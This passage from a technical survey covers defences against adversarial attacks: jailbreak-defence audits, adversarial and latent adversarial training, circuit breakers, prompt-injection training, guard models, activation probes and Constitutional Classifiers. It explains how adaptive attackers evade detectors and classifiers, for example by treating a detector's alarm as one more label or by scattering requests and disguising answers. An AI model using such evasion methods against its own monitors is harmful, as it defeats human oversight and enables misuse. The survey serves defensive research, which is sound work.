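The largest increase was Phi-4's, from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues suggest that scrambled characters weaken the refusals of a model that was already close to complying. That is possible, but the evidence is weak, because the p-value is about 0.03, unadjusted for the number of comparisons, and chance alone would produce roughly one such result among 30. Granite's fall from 56% to 28% under self-denoised smoothing is much harder to attribute to chance, although 43 of the 600 runs with that defence failed and don't count towards the results.

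An automated judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled the answers, and three people checked a subset. Robey and colleagues found that some judges count replies that point out meaningless text as jailbreaks. If Llama Guard made the same mistake, it would have exaggerated the attack success rate against SmoothLLM in particular.

Pratap and colleagues tested the conversation monitor differently, using attacks that spread a request over four messages. The attacks succeeded in 42.1% of 6,000 conversations, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 12% of the successful ones. It also raised an alarm in 15% of the conversations where no jailbreak occurred, so its alarms did not help distinguish the two. Pratap and colleagues did not run the same conversations without the monitor, so it is unclear from the 42.1% success rate whether the monitor helped or hurt. They also had to choose its stopping rule themselves,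 because the original work did not specify one.

The multi-message results show that a model that refuses single prompts can still be unsafe in longer conversations. DeepSeek-R1 went from 0% to 75.7%, while OLMo reached only 5%. The audit is good evidence that these defences don't reliably stop fluent jailbreaks, but weak evidence that they make models less safe.

### Why SmoothLLM stops some attacks and not others

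Robey and colleagues' own results were very different. Greedy coordinate gradient succeeded on 98% of attempts against undefended Vicuna and 51% against undefended Llama 2. With more than six copies and random character replacements, SmoothLLM cut both rates to below 1%. They also tried an adaptive attack. Because SmoothLLM has no usable gradient, they optimized strings against a smooth stand-in for it and tested them on the real defence. These strings worked no better than ones made for an undefended model.

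Both sets of results can be true because the attacks work differently. An optimized string depends on its exact characters, so scrambling some of them makes nearly every copy safe. A role-play prompt works through its meaning, which is still clear when 10% of the characters are scrambled, just as a text full of typing errors is still readable. The copies are then about as safe as the original prompt, so the vote has no added safety to amplify.

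The earlier experiments showed the same split. Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it reduced the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. When Ji and colleagues tried attacks made for undefended Vicuna on SmoothLLM, the optimized strings succeeded 0% of the time, PAIR 46% and AutoDAN 56%.

Even against optimized strings, SmoothLLM is probably weaker than the 2023 figures suggest. Chen and colleagues built a stronger search that attacks the whole defended system, and it got past SmoothLLM on 32% to 38% of 50 harmful requests, depending on the model. They judged success with a crude check for stock refusal phrases. SmoothLLM did comparatively well, since the same search almost completely defeated the perplexity filter and the other defences without randomness. But Chen and colleagues warn that the randomness may be making successful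 attacks harder for the search to find instead of removing them, as happened with several randomized image defences.

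## Experiments on adversarial training

Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences in 2018, and the only two whose robustness claims they could not refute were forms of adversarial training. Image classifiers trained this way have since become much more robust, mostly because researchers used more data and computing power. The method is harder to apply to language models because searching for attacks takes far longer with text than with images.

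### The objective and one training step

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. For classifiers the usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training pictures as they are. Adversarial training minimizes the average loss after the worst allowed change to each picture:

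min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over |*δ*|∞ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *x* for a picture, *y* for its correct label, *δ* for the attacker's change and *ε* for the perturbation budget. Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent. Bartoldson and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used typical settings for CIFAR-10:

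1. Take a batch of training pictures and start each at a random point within 8/255 of the original.
2. Attack each picture with ten steps of projected gradient descent, moving every value by 2/255 at a time.
3. Give the altered pictures to the model with their original labels, and change the weights to lower the loss.

An ordinary update runs the network forward once to get its answers and backward once to get the gradient. Each attack step also needs a forward and a backward pass, so an update with ten attack steps takes eleven pairs of passes instead of one. The computation grows by somewhat less than eleven times, because an attack step doesn't need gradients for the weights. If those gradients make up a third of the work of an ordinary update, the ratio is about 7.7. Bartoldson and colleagues put it at nine for their own training, which also processes the unaltered pictures.

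Suppose one input value in the linear dog-and-cat classifier averages *μ* above the midpoint for dogs and *μ* below it for cats. A weight of size *w* on that value adds *wμ* to a dog's average score but lets the attacker subtract *wε*. The weight helps only if *μ* is larger than *ε*, so adversarial training shrinks the weights on all the weaker clues. This can lower ordinary accuracy, as in the theoretical example of Tsipras and colleagues.

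*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) tries to correct a flaw in the objective. The attacker wants a wrong answer, but the formula has it maximize the loss, and the change with the highest loss can still leave the model's answer correct. Suppose one change gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and two wrong labels 0.30 each. The loss is 0.92, but the model is still right. Another change gives the correct label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.55, which makes the model wrong with a loss of only 0.80. An attack that maximizes the loss would choose the first change and fail. Aiming at each wrong label in turn avoids this problem.

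### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Early studies tested their models with different attacks, which made the results hard to compare. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step sizes automatically, and one of these tries to produce specific wrong labels. The third looks for the smallest change to an image that causes a wrong label. The fourth uses no gradients, which helps expose models that seem robust only because their gradients are not useful to an attacker. A model is counted as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

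AutoAttack is stronger than a long run of the standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested published ImageNet models against both. For eleven of them, accuracy was between 2 and 6 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD.

The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank models. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2018 scores 44.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 87.1% ordinary accuracy, while an undefended network scores 0%, with 94.8% ordinary accuracy. The 44.0% is now near the bottom of the leaderboard, but better attacks have lowered the score by only about three points since 2018, when Athalye and colleagues measured about 47% for adversarial training. By comparison, DiffPure, which cleans inputs with a diffusion model, lost 28 points in four years.

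A fixed test can still overestimate a model's robustness, so RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. This matters for the second entry on its CIFAR-10 list, *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes an adversarially trained network and removes small variations in its internal activity. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.3%, which would be the highest on the list. An adaptive attack that approximates the gradient of the added step cuts this to 73.1%, slightly below the 73.7% of the same network without MeanSparse. On another network, MeanSparse seemed to raise accuracy from 71.1% to 72.1%, but accuracy under the adaptive attack was 68.9%.

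The MeanSparse paper had tried its own adaptive attack on a smaller network and still found a clear gain. The leaderboard results suggest that this attack was too weak, although the networks differ. *VanillaBench* uses only the AutoAttack scores, so it still names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

### The best results on images

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest CIFAR-10 result, with 75.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 95.8% on ordinary pictures. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% under attack and 83.9% on ordinary pictures. The usual attack budget on ImageNet is only 4/255, so the two scores under attack are not comparable.

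Neither model is on the RobustBench lists, where the top ImageNet entry scores 62.1%. According to *VanillaBench*, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to the current record. Someone may have beaten both results without submitting a model.

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from better training data. Schmidt and colleagues had argued that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures. From 2021, researchers used image generators to make millions more. The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, for three sizes of network, using the lowest figure that RobustBench lists for each.

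| Synthetic pictures used in training | ResNet-18 (small) | WideResNet-28-10 (medium) | WideResNet-70-16 (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (2021) | 56.7 | 60.7 | 64.2 |
| 100 million (2021) | 58.5 | 63.4 | 66.1 |
| 20 million for the medium network, 50 million for the large one, from a better generator (2023) | – | 67.3 | 70.7 |

The large network beats the small one by about 7.5 points in both 2021 rows. Using a hundred times as many pictures added only two to three points. The better generator, with fewer pictures, then added 3.9 points for the medium network and 4.6 for the large one. These are rough estimates of each factor's contribution, because the rows come from different studies with different training methods.

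Wu and colleagues tested the effect of synthetic data more directly by training a vision transformer, a type of network that needs a lot of data, on different mixtures of real and generated pictures. With real pictures alone, it reached 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step attack and 77.2% on ordinary pictures. With nine generated pictures for every real one, both figures rose by about 17 points, to 73.8% and 94.4%.

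Longer training also improved accuracy under AutoAttack. The smaller transformer reached 71.3% after 2,000 passes through the equivalent of the original training set and 72.5% after 6,000. A larger transformer reached 72.2% after 2,000 passes and 75.0% after 10,000. At the reported speed, the 10,000-pass run would have taken about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI chips, even though the images were only 32 by 32 pixels.

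### Scaling up on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues increased the network's size, the variety of pictures and the amount of computing. This table gives their results under a 20-step attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack. The computing column gives amounts relative to the first row.

| Network | Pictures available for training | Computing | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
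| Base | 1.3 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | 1.3 million | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | 1.3 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Large | 13 million | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | 13 million | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| Huge | 13 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| Huge | 1.3 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Larger networks needed more training images to be worthwhile. With 1.3 million images, moving from the large network to the huge one added 0.2 points of robust accuracy for more than three times the compute. With 13 million images, the same change added 2.2 points. The greater variety of images also helped by itself, since the large network gained 1.4 points from the bigger collection with no extra compute.

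The largest collection came from the web and had captions instead of labels, so Wang and colleagues trained the network to match each attacked picture to its caption. A network with a billion weights then produced the 71.0% result. The best earlier model reached 59.6% with about a twelfth of the computation.

The researchers reduced the computation needed by dividing training into two stages. The first stage, which made up most of the training, used shrunken images and only one or two attack steps. The second was much shorter and used full-size images and three attack steps. They estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation.

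Networks trained only on weak, one-step attacks can learn to resist those attacks while remaining vulnerable to others, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network that kept 80% ordinary accuracy after one-step training at a budget of 12/255 but had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. More careful one-step methods avoided this failure and reached about 32%. A developer who tested only with the training attack could easily miss the problem.

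### How much further scale could go

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this progress could continue. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, then fitted a formula of the kind that language-model developers use:

loss = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while *E* is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. In the full version, *B* and *E* depend on how realistic the generated pictures are.

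The formula was useful for planning because it implied that the previous record-holder was too large for its training data. A smaller network trained on more pictures beat it by about one point with the same computing power, and training with more computing power then produced the 73.7% model.

The long-range forecast is much less encouraging. Robust accuracy is predicted to level off at about 90%, and reaching that would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is about a billion times the computation used in the largest run, which produced the 73.7% model with a little over 10²¹ calculations. The forecast also assumes one family of networks and the current training method. Its exact number is therefore unreliable, but the forecast is still strong evidence that scaling up the current method won't solve the problem at an affordable price.

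The 90% ceiling is partly due to the test itself. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the best model. Assuming they would have labelled all the others correctly, their average accuracy was 90.5%. The team judged that 727 of the pictures no longer showed what their labels said, and some clearly showed a different object. Excluding these raises the model's score from 73.7% to 79.5%.

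Three researchers are a small sample, and the attack targeted the model, so the study doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a consistent observation from a lecture, where the audience saw pictures altered to turn a house into a road and a sea into a mountain. The audience chose the attacker's labels from a short list. Attacks that also change what people see may be a sign of progress, since a network that ignores invisible changes can be fooled only by visible ones.

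Later work has not overturned the forecast. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still cites the plateau near 90%. Wu and colleagues beat the 73.7% model by only 1.3 points, even though they used a kind of network the formula did not cover.

### Changes the training did not include

A network trained against one kind of change often gains some protection against others. Wang and colleagues trained a network only on L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, then tested it against L2 changes of up to 2 and L1 changes of up to 75. The L2 budget is enough to move four colour values from minimum to maximum, and the L1 budget is enough to move 75. These attacks can concentrate their changes in a few places, while the training attacks spread theirs over the whole picture. The network had 70.4% accuracy against the L2 attacks and 46.7% against the L1 attacks. The best earlier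 figures for networks trained on L-infinity changes were 56.2% and 33.8%.

The design of the network also affects robustness. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, replaced the first layer of several networks with a short stack of convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels step by step. This improved robustness to the changes used in training, and to other changes even more.

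Some of the apparent transfer probably comes from picture size. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, one earlier network's L1 accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.8% when it was tested on pictures 320 pixels wide instead of 224, but its L-infinity accuracy rose only from 57.7% to 59.4%. A fixed L1 budget covers about twice as many pixels in the larger picture, so the attack is weaker relative to the picture.

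Adversarial training can fail to protect a model against changes very different from those used in training. In the DiffPure experiments, slightly bending the images defeated a classifier trained on L-infinity attacks. Bending moves edges by a pixel or so, which can change individual pixel values by far more than 8/255. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) considers it an open question whether training against small changes helps against large ones that leave the correct label the same.

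### Stored attacks and fresh attacks

These results depend on computing a new attack at every training step. A stored collection of attacks would not work as well, as the linear classifier shows. The best attack on it moves each of the 3,072 values up or down according to the sign of its weight, so a stored attack covers only one of 2³⁰⁷² possible patterns. If the developer trains on pictures altered in that pattern, the weights change to counter it, and some of their signs flip. The old pattern then does little harm, but the attacker can work out a new one from the new signs.

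Adversarial training generates new attacks as the model's weights change, which exposes its new weaknesses. If the search for attacks is strong enough, the model becomes robust to most changes within the space searched, including ones not used in training. This reasoning doesn't extend outside that space, so robustness there has to be tested separately.

Attacks on language models are harder to search for than attacks on image models. For images, the search space is easy to define and ten steps explore it well. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so greedy coordinate gradient uses the gradient only to suggest replacement tokens and then tests them. A standard run tests about 250,000 candidate strings for a single attack. Possible prompts also include stories, translations and role-play, and no single search method covers them all. Scale also helps less than it does for images. *The Impact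 of Scaling Training Data* notes that larger language models are not consistently more robust.

The main published results are from 2024 and concern small models that are now outdated, but the methods are still in use.

### Training on attacks in text

The method that needs the fewest resources is to collect attacks, write the correct response to each and train the model on the pairs. Sizhe Chen and colleagues did this for prompt injection in *StruQ* (2024). They separated the user's request from the untrusted text with reserved markers, then trained models to answer the request and ignore instructions in the untrusted text. Handwritten injections almost stopped working, and the models remained about as useful as before. But greedy coordinate gradient, an attack that was not in the training data, still succeeded 58% of the time against a small Llama model, down from 97%.

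In *HarmBench* (2024), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues search for attack strings during training. A full search before every update would be far too slow, so their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of strings and improves some of them a little each time. The model learns to refuse harmful requests even when these strings are attached, and it also trains on ordinary conversations so that it doesn't refuse everything.

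After adversarial training, greedy coordinate gradient succeeded only about 6% of the time, compared with about 30% against Llama 2, one of the most robust open models at the time. PAIR, which rewrites the request in fluent English, still succeeded about half the time. Most of the protection was against optimized strings, the kind of attack used in training. The training also made the model less capable. It scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, compared with 7.6 for a standard version of the same base model.

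### Latent adversarial training

Another approach is to attack the numbers inside the model instead of the words. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes it through many layers that transform it. These numbers can change by small amounts, so gradients can guide the attack as they do for images.

FreeLB, a method from 2020, alters the embeddings. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which FreeLB takes three attack steps, adds up the weight gradients from all of them and then updates the weights once. This saves computing because each pass through the network both strengthens the attack and contributes to the training.

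Latent adversarial training alters the activations, the numbers in the layers between input and output. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published a version for jailbreaks in 2024:

1. Take a harmful request, a harmful reply and a refusal.
2. Use gradients to find a change to the activations, within an L2 limit, that makes the harmful reply more likely.
3. With that change in place, adjust the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely.
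4. Train on harmless requests as well, to preserve the model's normal behaviour.

The idea is that many different jailbreaks may produce similar activity inside the model, so training against a whole region of internal states could protect against prompts nobody has written yet. In the researchers' tests, models trained this way resisted jailbreaks better than those trained with R2D2, took orders of magnitude less compute to train, and lost little general ability.

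The drawback is that the perturbation budget no longer corresponds to anything an attacker does. Some changes to the activations may not match any possible prompt, so the model is trained to resist attacks that can't happen. A prompt might also move the activations far beyond the budget. Nobody can list the prompts that an L2 budget on activations covers, whereas the developer of an image model can say which pictures the training attacks covered.

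### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers also work on a model's internal activity, but without simulating an attacker. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced them in 2024, reasoning that a model has to represent harmful content internally to write it, whatever the prompt. Training disrupts those representations so that the model can't finish a harmful answer even if a jailbreak gets it to start one.

The method needs a set of harmful texts and a set of ordinary ones. Let *h*₀ be the original model's internal activity on a text and *h* the activity of the model in training. The loss has two parts:

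- On harmful texts, max(0, cos(*h*, *h*₀)), where the cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.
- On ordinary texts, the distance between *h* and *h*₀.

The first part pushes activity on harmful content away from its original direction, and the second keeps everything else as it was. When the model later begins a harmful answer, its output usually turns into a refusal or nonsense.

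Across a range of attacks not used in training, the average success rate fell from 77% to 10% on Mistral 7B and from 38% to 4% on Llama 3 8B. MT-Bench scores fell by less than 1%, much less than with R2D2. If the reasoning is right, the defender doesn't have to search for prompts. The reasoning fails if an attacker can get harmful content out of the model through internal states that the training texts didn't produce. Adaptive attackers have since succeeded against circuit breakers far more often than the attacks in these tests did.

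### Preference training against prompt injection

SecAlign, also from 2024, is Sizhe Chen and colleagues' successor to StruQ. Each training example has an input with an injected instruction, a good reply that answers the user and a bad reply that obeys the injection. StruQ only made the good reply more likely. SecAlign uses preference training, which also makes the bad one less likely. For each example it minimizes

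−ln *S*( *β* ln[*π*(good)/*π*₀(good)] − *β* ln[*π*(bad)/*π*₀(bad)] )

Here *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, *π*₀ is that probability before training, *β* is a constant and *S* is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Halving the probability of the bad reply lowers the loss as much as doubling that of the good one. But a probability can't double past 1 and can keep halving indefinitely, so there is usually more room to make the bad reply less likely.

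Chen and colleagues report success rates below 10% for a variety of injections, including optimized ones much stronger than the simple injections used in training. They also report that usefulness stayed about the same. In 2025 they applied the method to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

SecAlign trains on a stored collection of injections, yet it resists optimized strings better than the argument about stored attacks would predict. The simple injections were probably enough to teach the model a general rule, which is to ignore instructions in the untrusted part of the input. But the training doesn't check that the rule holds for inputs unlike the examples, and an adaptive search later got past a SecAlign model in most attempts. AI companies deal with this by repeatedly attacking their own models and retraining them on whatever works, which extends the search for as long as the company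 funds it.

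## Experiments on AI systems that supervise other AI systems

Unlike adversarial training, AI supervision leaves the model it protects unchanged. The first AI supervisors protected image classifiers, and they failed against attackers who took them into account. The supervisors that now protect language models have resisted attacks much better, though some attackers have still defeated them.

### Detector networks for images

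Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to the inner layers of an image classifier. They made an attacked copy of every training picture and trained the detector to tell the copies from the originals, keeping the classifier's weights fixed. The detector worked well on CIFAR-10 and on ten categories from ImageNet, although people could barely see the changes the attacks made. A detector trained on one attack also caught similar and weaker attacks.

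Metzen and colleagues expected attackers to target the detector as well as the classifier. They built an attack that follows two gradients at once, one that raises the classifier's error and one that lowers the probability the detector assigns to the input being adversarial. They then trained the detector on newly generated attacks of this kind to make it more robust.

Later that year, Carlini and Wagner (2017) got past all ten detection methods they tested in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They rebuilt the detector of Metzen and colleagues without the hardening step, and it caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack not designed to avoid detection, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of untouched pictures. An attack on the classifier and detector together then defeated the detector completely. The average L2 size of the change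 rose from 0.169 to 0.227, but the change was still invisible.

An attacker can treat the detector's alarm as one more label. A classifier with ten labels and a detector then becomes a classifier with eleven labels, the last of which is "attack". A standard attack that aims for a chosen wrong label will also avoid the alarm. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the detector. When Carlini and Wagner trained two detectors on different halves of the data, attacks made for one fooled the other 84% of the time, or 98% with somewhat larger changes to the inputs.

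Some detectors worked only because of a quirk in their test data. One method detected attacked images of handwritten digits because the attacks had left faint marks in the borders, which are blank in genuine scans. An attacker could evade it by leaving the borders unchanged, and on CIFAR-10 the method found no difference between genuine and attacked images.

These experiments did not settle whether hardened detectors could work. Tramèr's later reduction suggests that a detector able to withstand every small change to its input would be nearly as hard to build as a robust classifier.

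### Guard models and judges

Most supervisors of language models look for harmful content instead of traces of tampering. Harmful content is a more stable target, because an attacker can change the wording of a request but still needs a useful answer.

A guard model is a language model trained to supervise another AI system. Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023), which has seven billion parameters (weights), reads a prompt or a reply and labels it safe or unsafe using a written list of harm categories that operators can edit. *RePolicy* (2026) compares several current guards, including Llama Guard 4 and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1.

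Newer and larger guard models aren't always better. *RealGuard* (2026) measured them by F1, a score out of 100 that drops when a guard misses harmful content or raises false alarms. Llama Guard 3 scored 69 on users' requests and took 29 milliseconds. Llama Guard 4, which is 50% larger, scored 66 and took 62 milliseconds.

A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge without additional training if the operator gives it written instructions. However, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a judge as capable as the guarded model could double the cost of every request.

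Some supervisor models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that take the operator's policy as input along with the content, so the operator can change the policy without retraining them. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that, on a test that required correct verdicts under several policies at once, the larger model was right 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 was right 43.2% of the time.

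Reasoning takes a lot of computing. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, often after a small, fast classifier has picked out content on sensitive topics. Even so, this reasoning accounted for up to 16% of all computing in some launches. The company also accepts that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat a supervisor that reasons from the policy alone.

It is unclear how much written reasoning helps a guard model. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a guard with 395 million parameters and no written reasoning performed about as well as a far larger one that wrote out its reasoning. The larger model had usually reached its verdict before it wrote the reasons. This could mean that moderation doesn't require reasoning, or that current tests are too easy to show its benefits. *ConsisGuard* (2026) cites other evidence that models' stated reasons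 can be only weakly connected to their decisions, so auditors can't assume that an explanation shows how a model reached its verdict.

A compromise is for the guard to reason only when reasoning seems useful. *AdaGuard* (2026) trained small models to make that choice, and they reasoned in about half of cases. Its four-billion-parameter guard scored within 0.2 F1 points of the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard.

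### Probes on internal activity

At each token, the simplest probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight and sums the results to get a harm score. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. In an early test, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that such probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*).

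Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares some of these probes with language models acting as judges. It shows the percentage of each kind of input that each supervisor misclassified. The first two columns give the rates of false alarms, and the others give the rates of missed attacks.

| Supervisor | Ordinary coding prompts | Harmless security questions | Short attacks | Very long attacks | Attacks over several messages | Attacks rewritten as stories |
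|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.2 | 6.7 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 33.9 |
| Simple averaging probe | 1.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |

The simple probe misses attacks in long prompts because it averages over the whole prompt. If a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 50 harmful ones that score +10 and the rest score −1, the average is still about −0.999. The chosen probe instead takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, which solves this problem but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to be flagged. One design that relied on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

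The chosen probe had a similar overall error rate to the language-model judges and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain worked slightly better than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. The work informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and the table's last column shows how much even a simple rewrite can hide.

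The newest results look stronger. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with 350,000 parameters to monitor Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, and the researchers trained it on about a million labelled passages to learn where harm starts and stops. With each supervisor's threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose model acting as a judge, caught 72.7%.

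That gap overstates the probe's lead. The probe also flagged more harmless passages (10.8% against 7.2%), and it caught almost the same share of harmful conversations as Kimi K3 (94.1% against 92.6%). The same labelling procedure produced the training labels and the test answers, so the probe was trained on the conventions used to score it, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt. The probe's advantage seems to be mainly in finding where in a conversation the harm occurs.

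Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had beaten Beam's own safeguards. The overall success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted attacks flagged by the probe as blocked. This was a static test, because the attacker had never received feedback from the probe. Even so, the probe failed to flag at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested.

A probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) warns that routine changes, such as fine-tuning or storing the weights less precisely, could make a probe unreliable. A company may therefore have to retest and retrain the probe after each update.

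### The first Constitutional Classifiers

The most thoroughly attacked supervisors in the published literature are those of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, designed them to stop universal jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They built the classifiers as follows:

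1. Write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what is harmful and what is allowed. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, but recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. Have a language model without safety training write requests and answers for every category on the list.
3. Translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks.
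4. Train one classifier to judge users' prompts and another to judge the model's answers, adding a large pool of harmless text to limit false refusals.

If a new threat appears, the developers can edit the list and generate new examples. The list of allowed content matters as much as the list of harmful content, because without it the classifiers would learn to block anything that mentions chemistry.

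Users see an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output classifier can't wait for the complete text. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Stopping is irreversible, so the highest estimate determines whether an answer is stopped. Training on the highest estimate alone was unstable because only one token in each answer affected the weights. Sharma and colleagues therefore began by training on the estimate at every token and gradually shifted to the highest one.

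Researchers tested a prototype of a classifier-guarded model through a bounty programme. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that made the model answer ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours on the task (plausible range 3,200 to 7,400) and earned $95,000 in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One apparent success came from a software fault that kept sending text to the user after the classifier had flagged it.

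The prototype of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for commercial use. A later version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. It cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, according to the company's summary for general readers, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It needed 23.7% more computing than the unguarded model. In a sample of 5,000 live conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested as a judge with three kinds of prompt, was less robust than the classifiers, refused more and cost more.

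The bounty result and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems. The best human test of a chemical-weapons version was a public demonstration in February 2025, in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody succeeded for five days. Four participants then did, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000. The conditions favoured the attackers. An automatic grader showed them whether an answer was good enough, which a real criminal would have to find out by following the instructions, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week.

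### Judging both sides of the conversation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material so that the input classifier missed it, or get the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier missed it. Both attacks worked because each classifier checked too little of the conversation.

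The disguises made the model less capable. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another. The difference between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

Their solution was an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt, then judges the answer together with the prompt as the model writes. A strange word in the answer is easier to understand if the prompt has defined it. This classifier used 50% more computing than the old pair of classifiers, so they developed two systems that use less. The table shows how each did against paid red-teamers. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

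| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Computing, relative to the old design | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

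The counts are too small to rank the newer systems. If the final system were as weak as the old one, it would still do this well by chance about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If they were all as weak as the old one, they would do this well less than 5% of the time, so judging both sides of the conversation probably helps. However, this calculation assumes that the discoveries were independent, and one skilled person may have made several. The questions and payments also changed between rounds.

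### How a cascade saves computing

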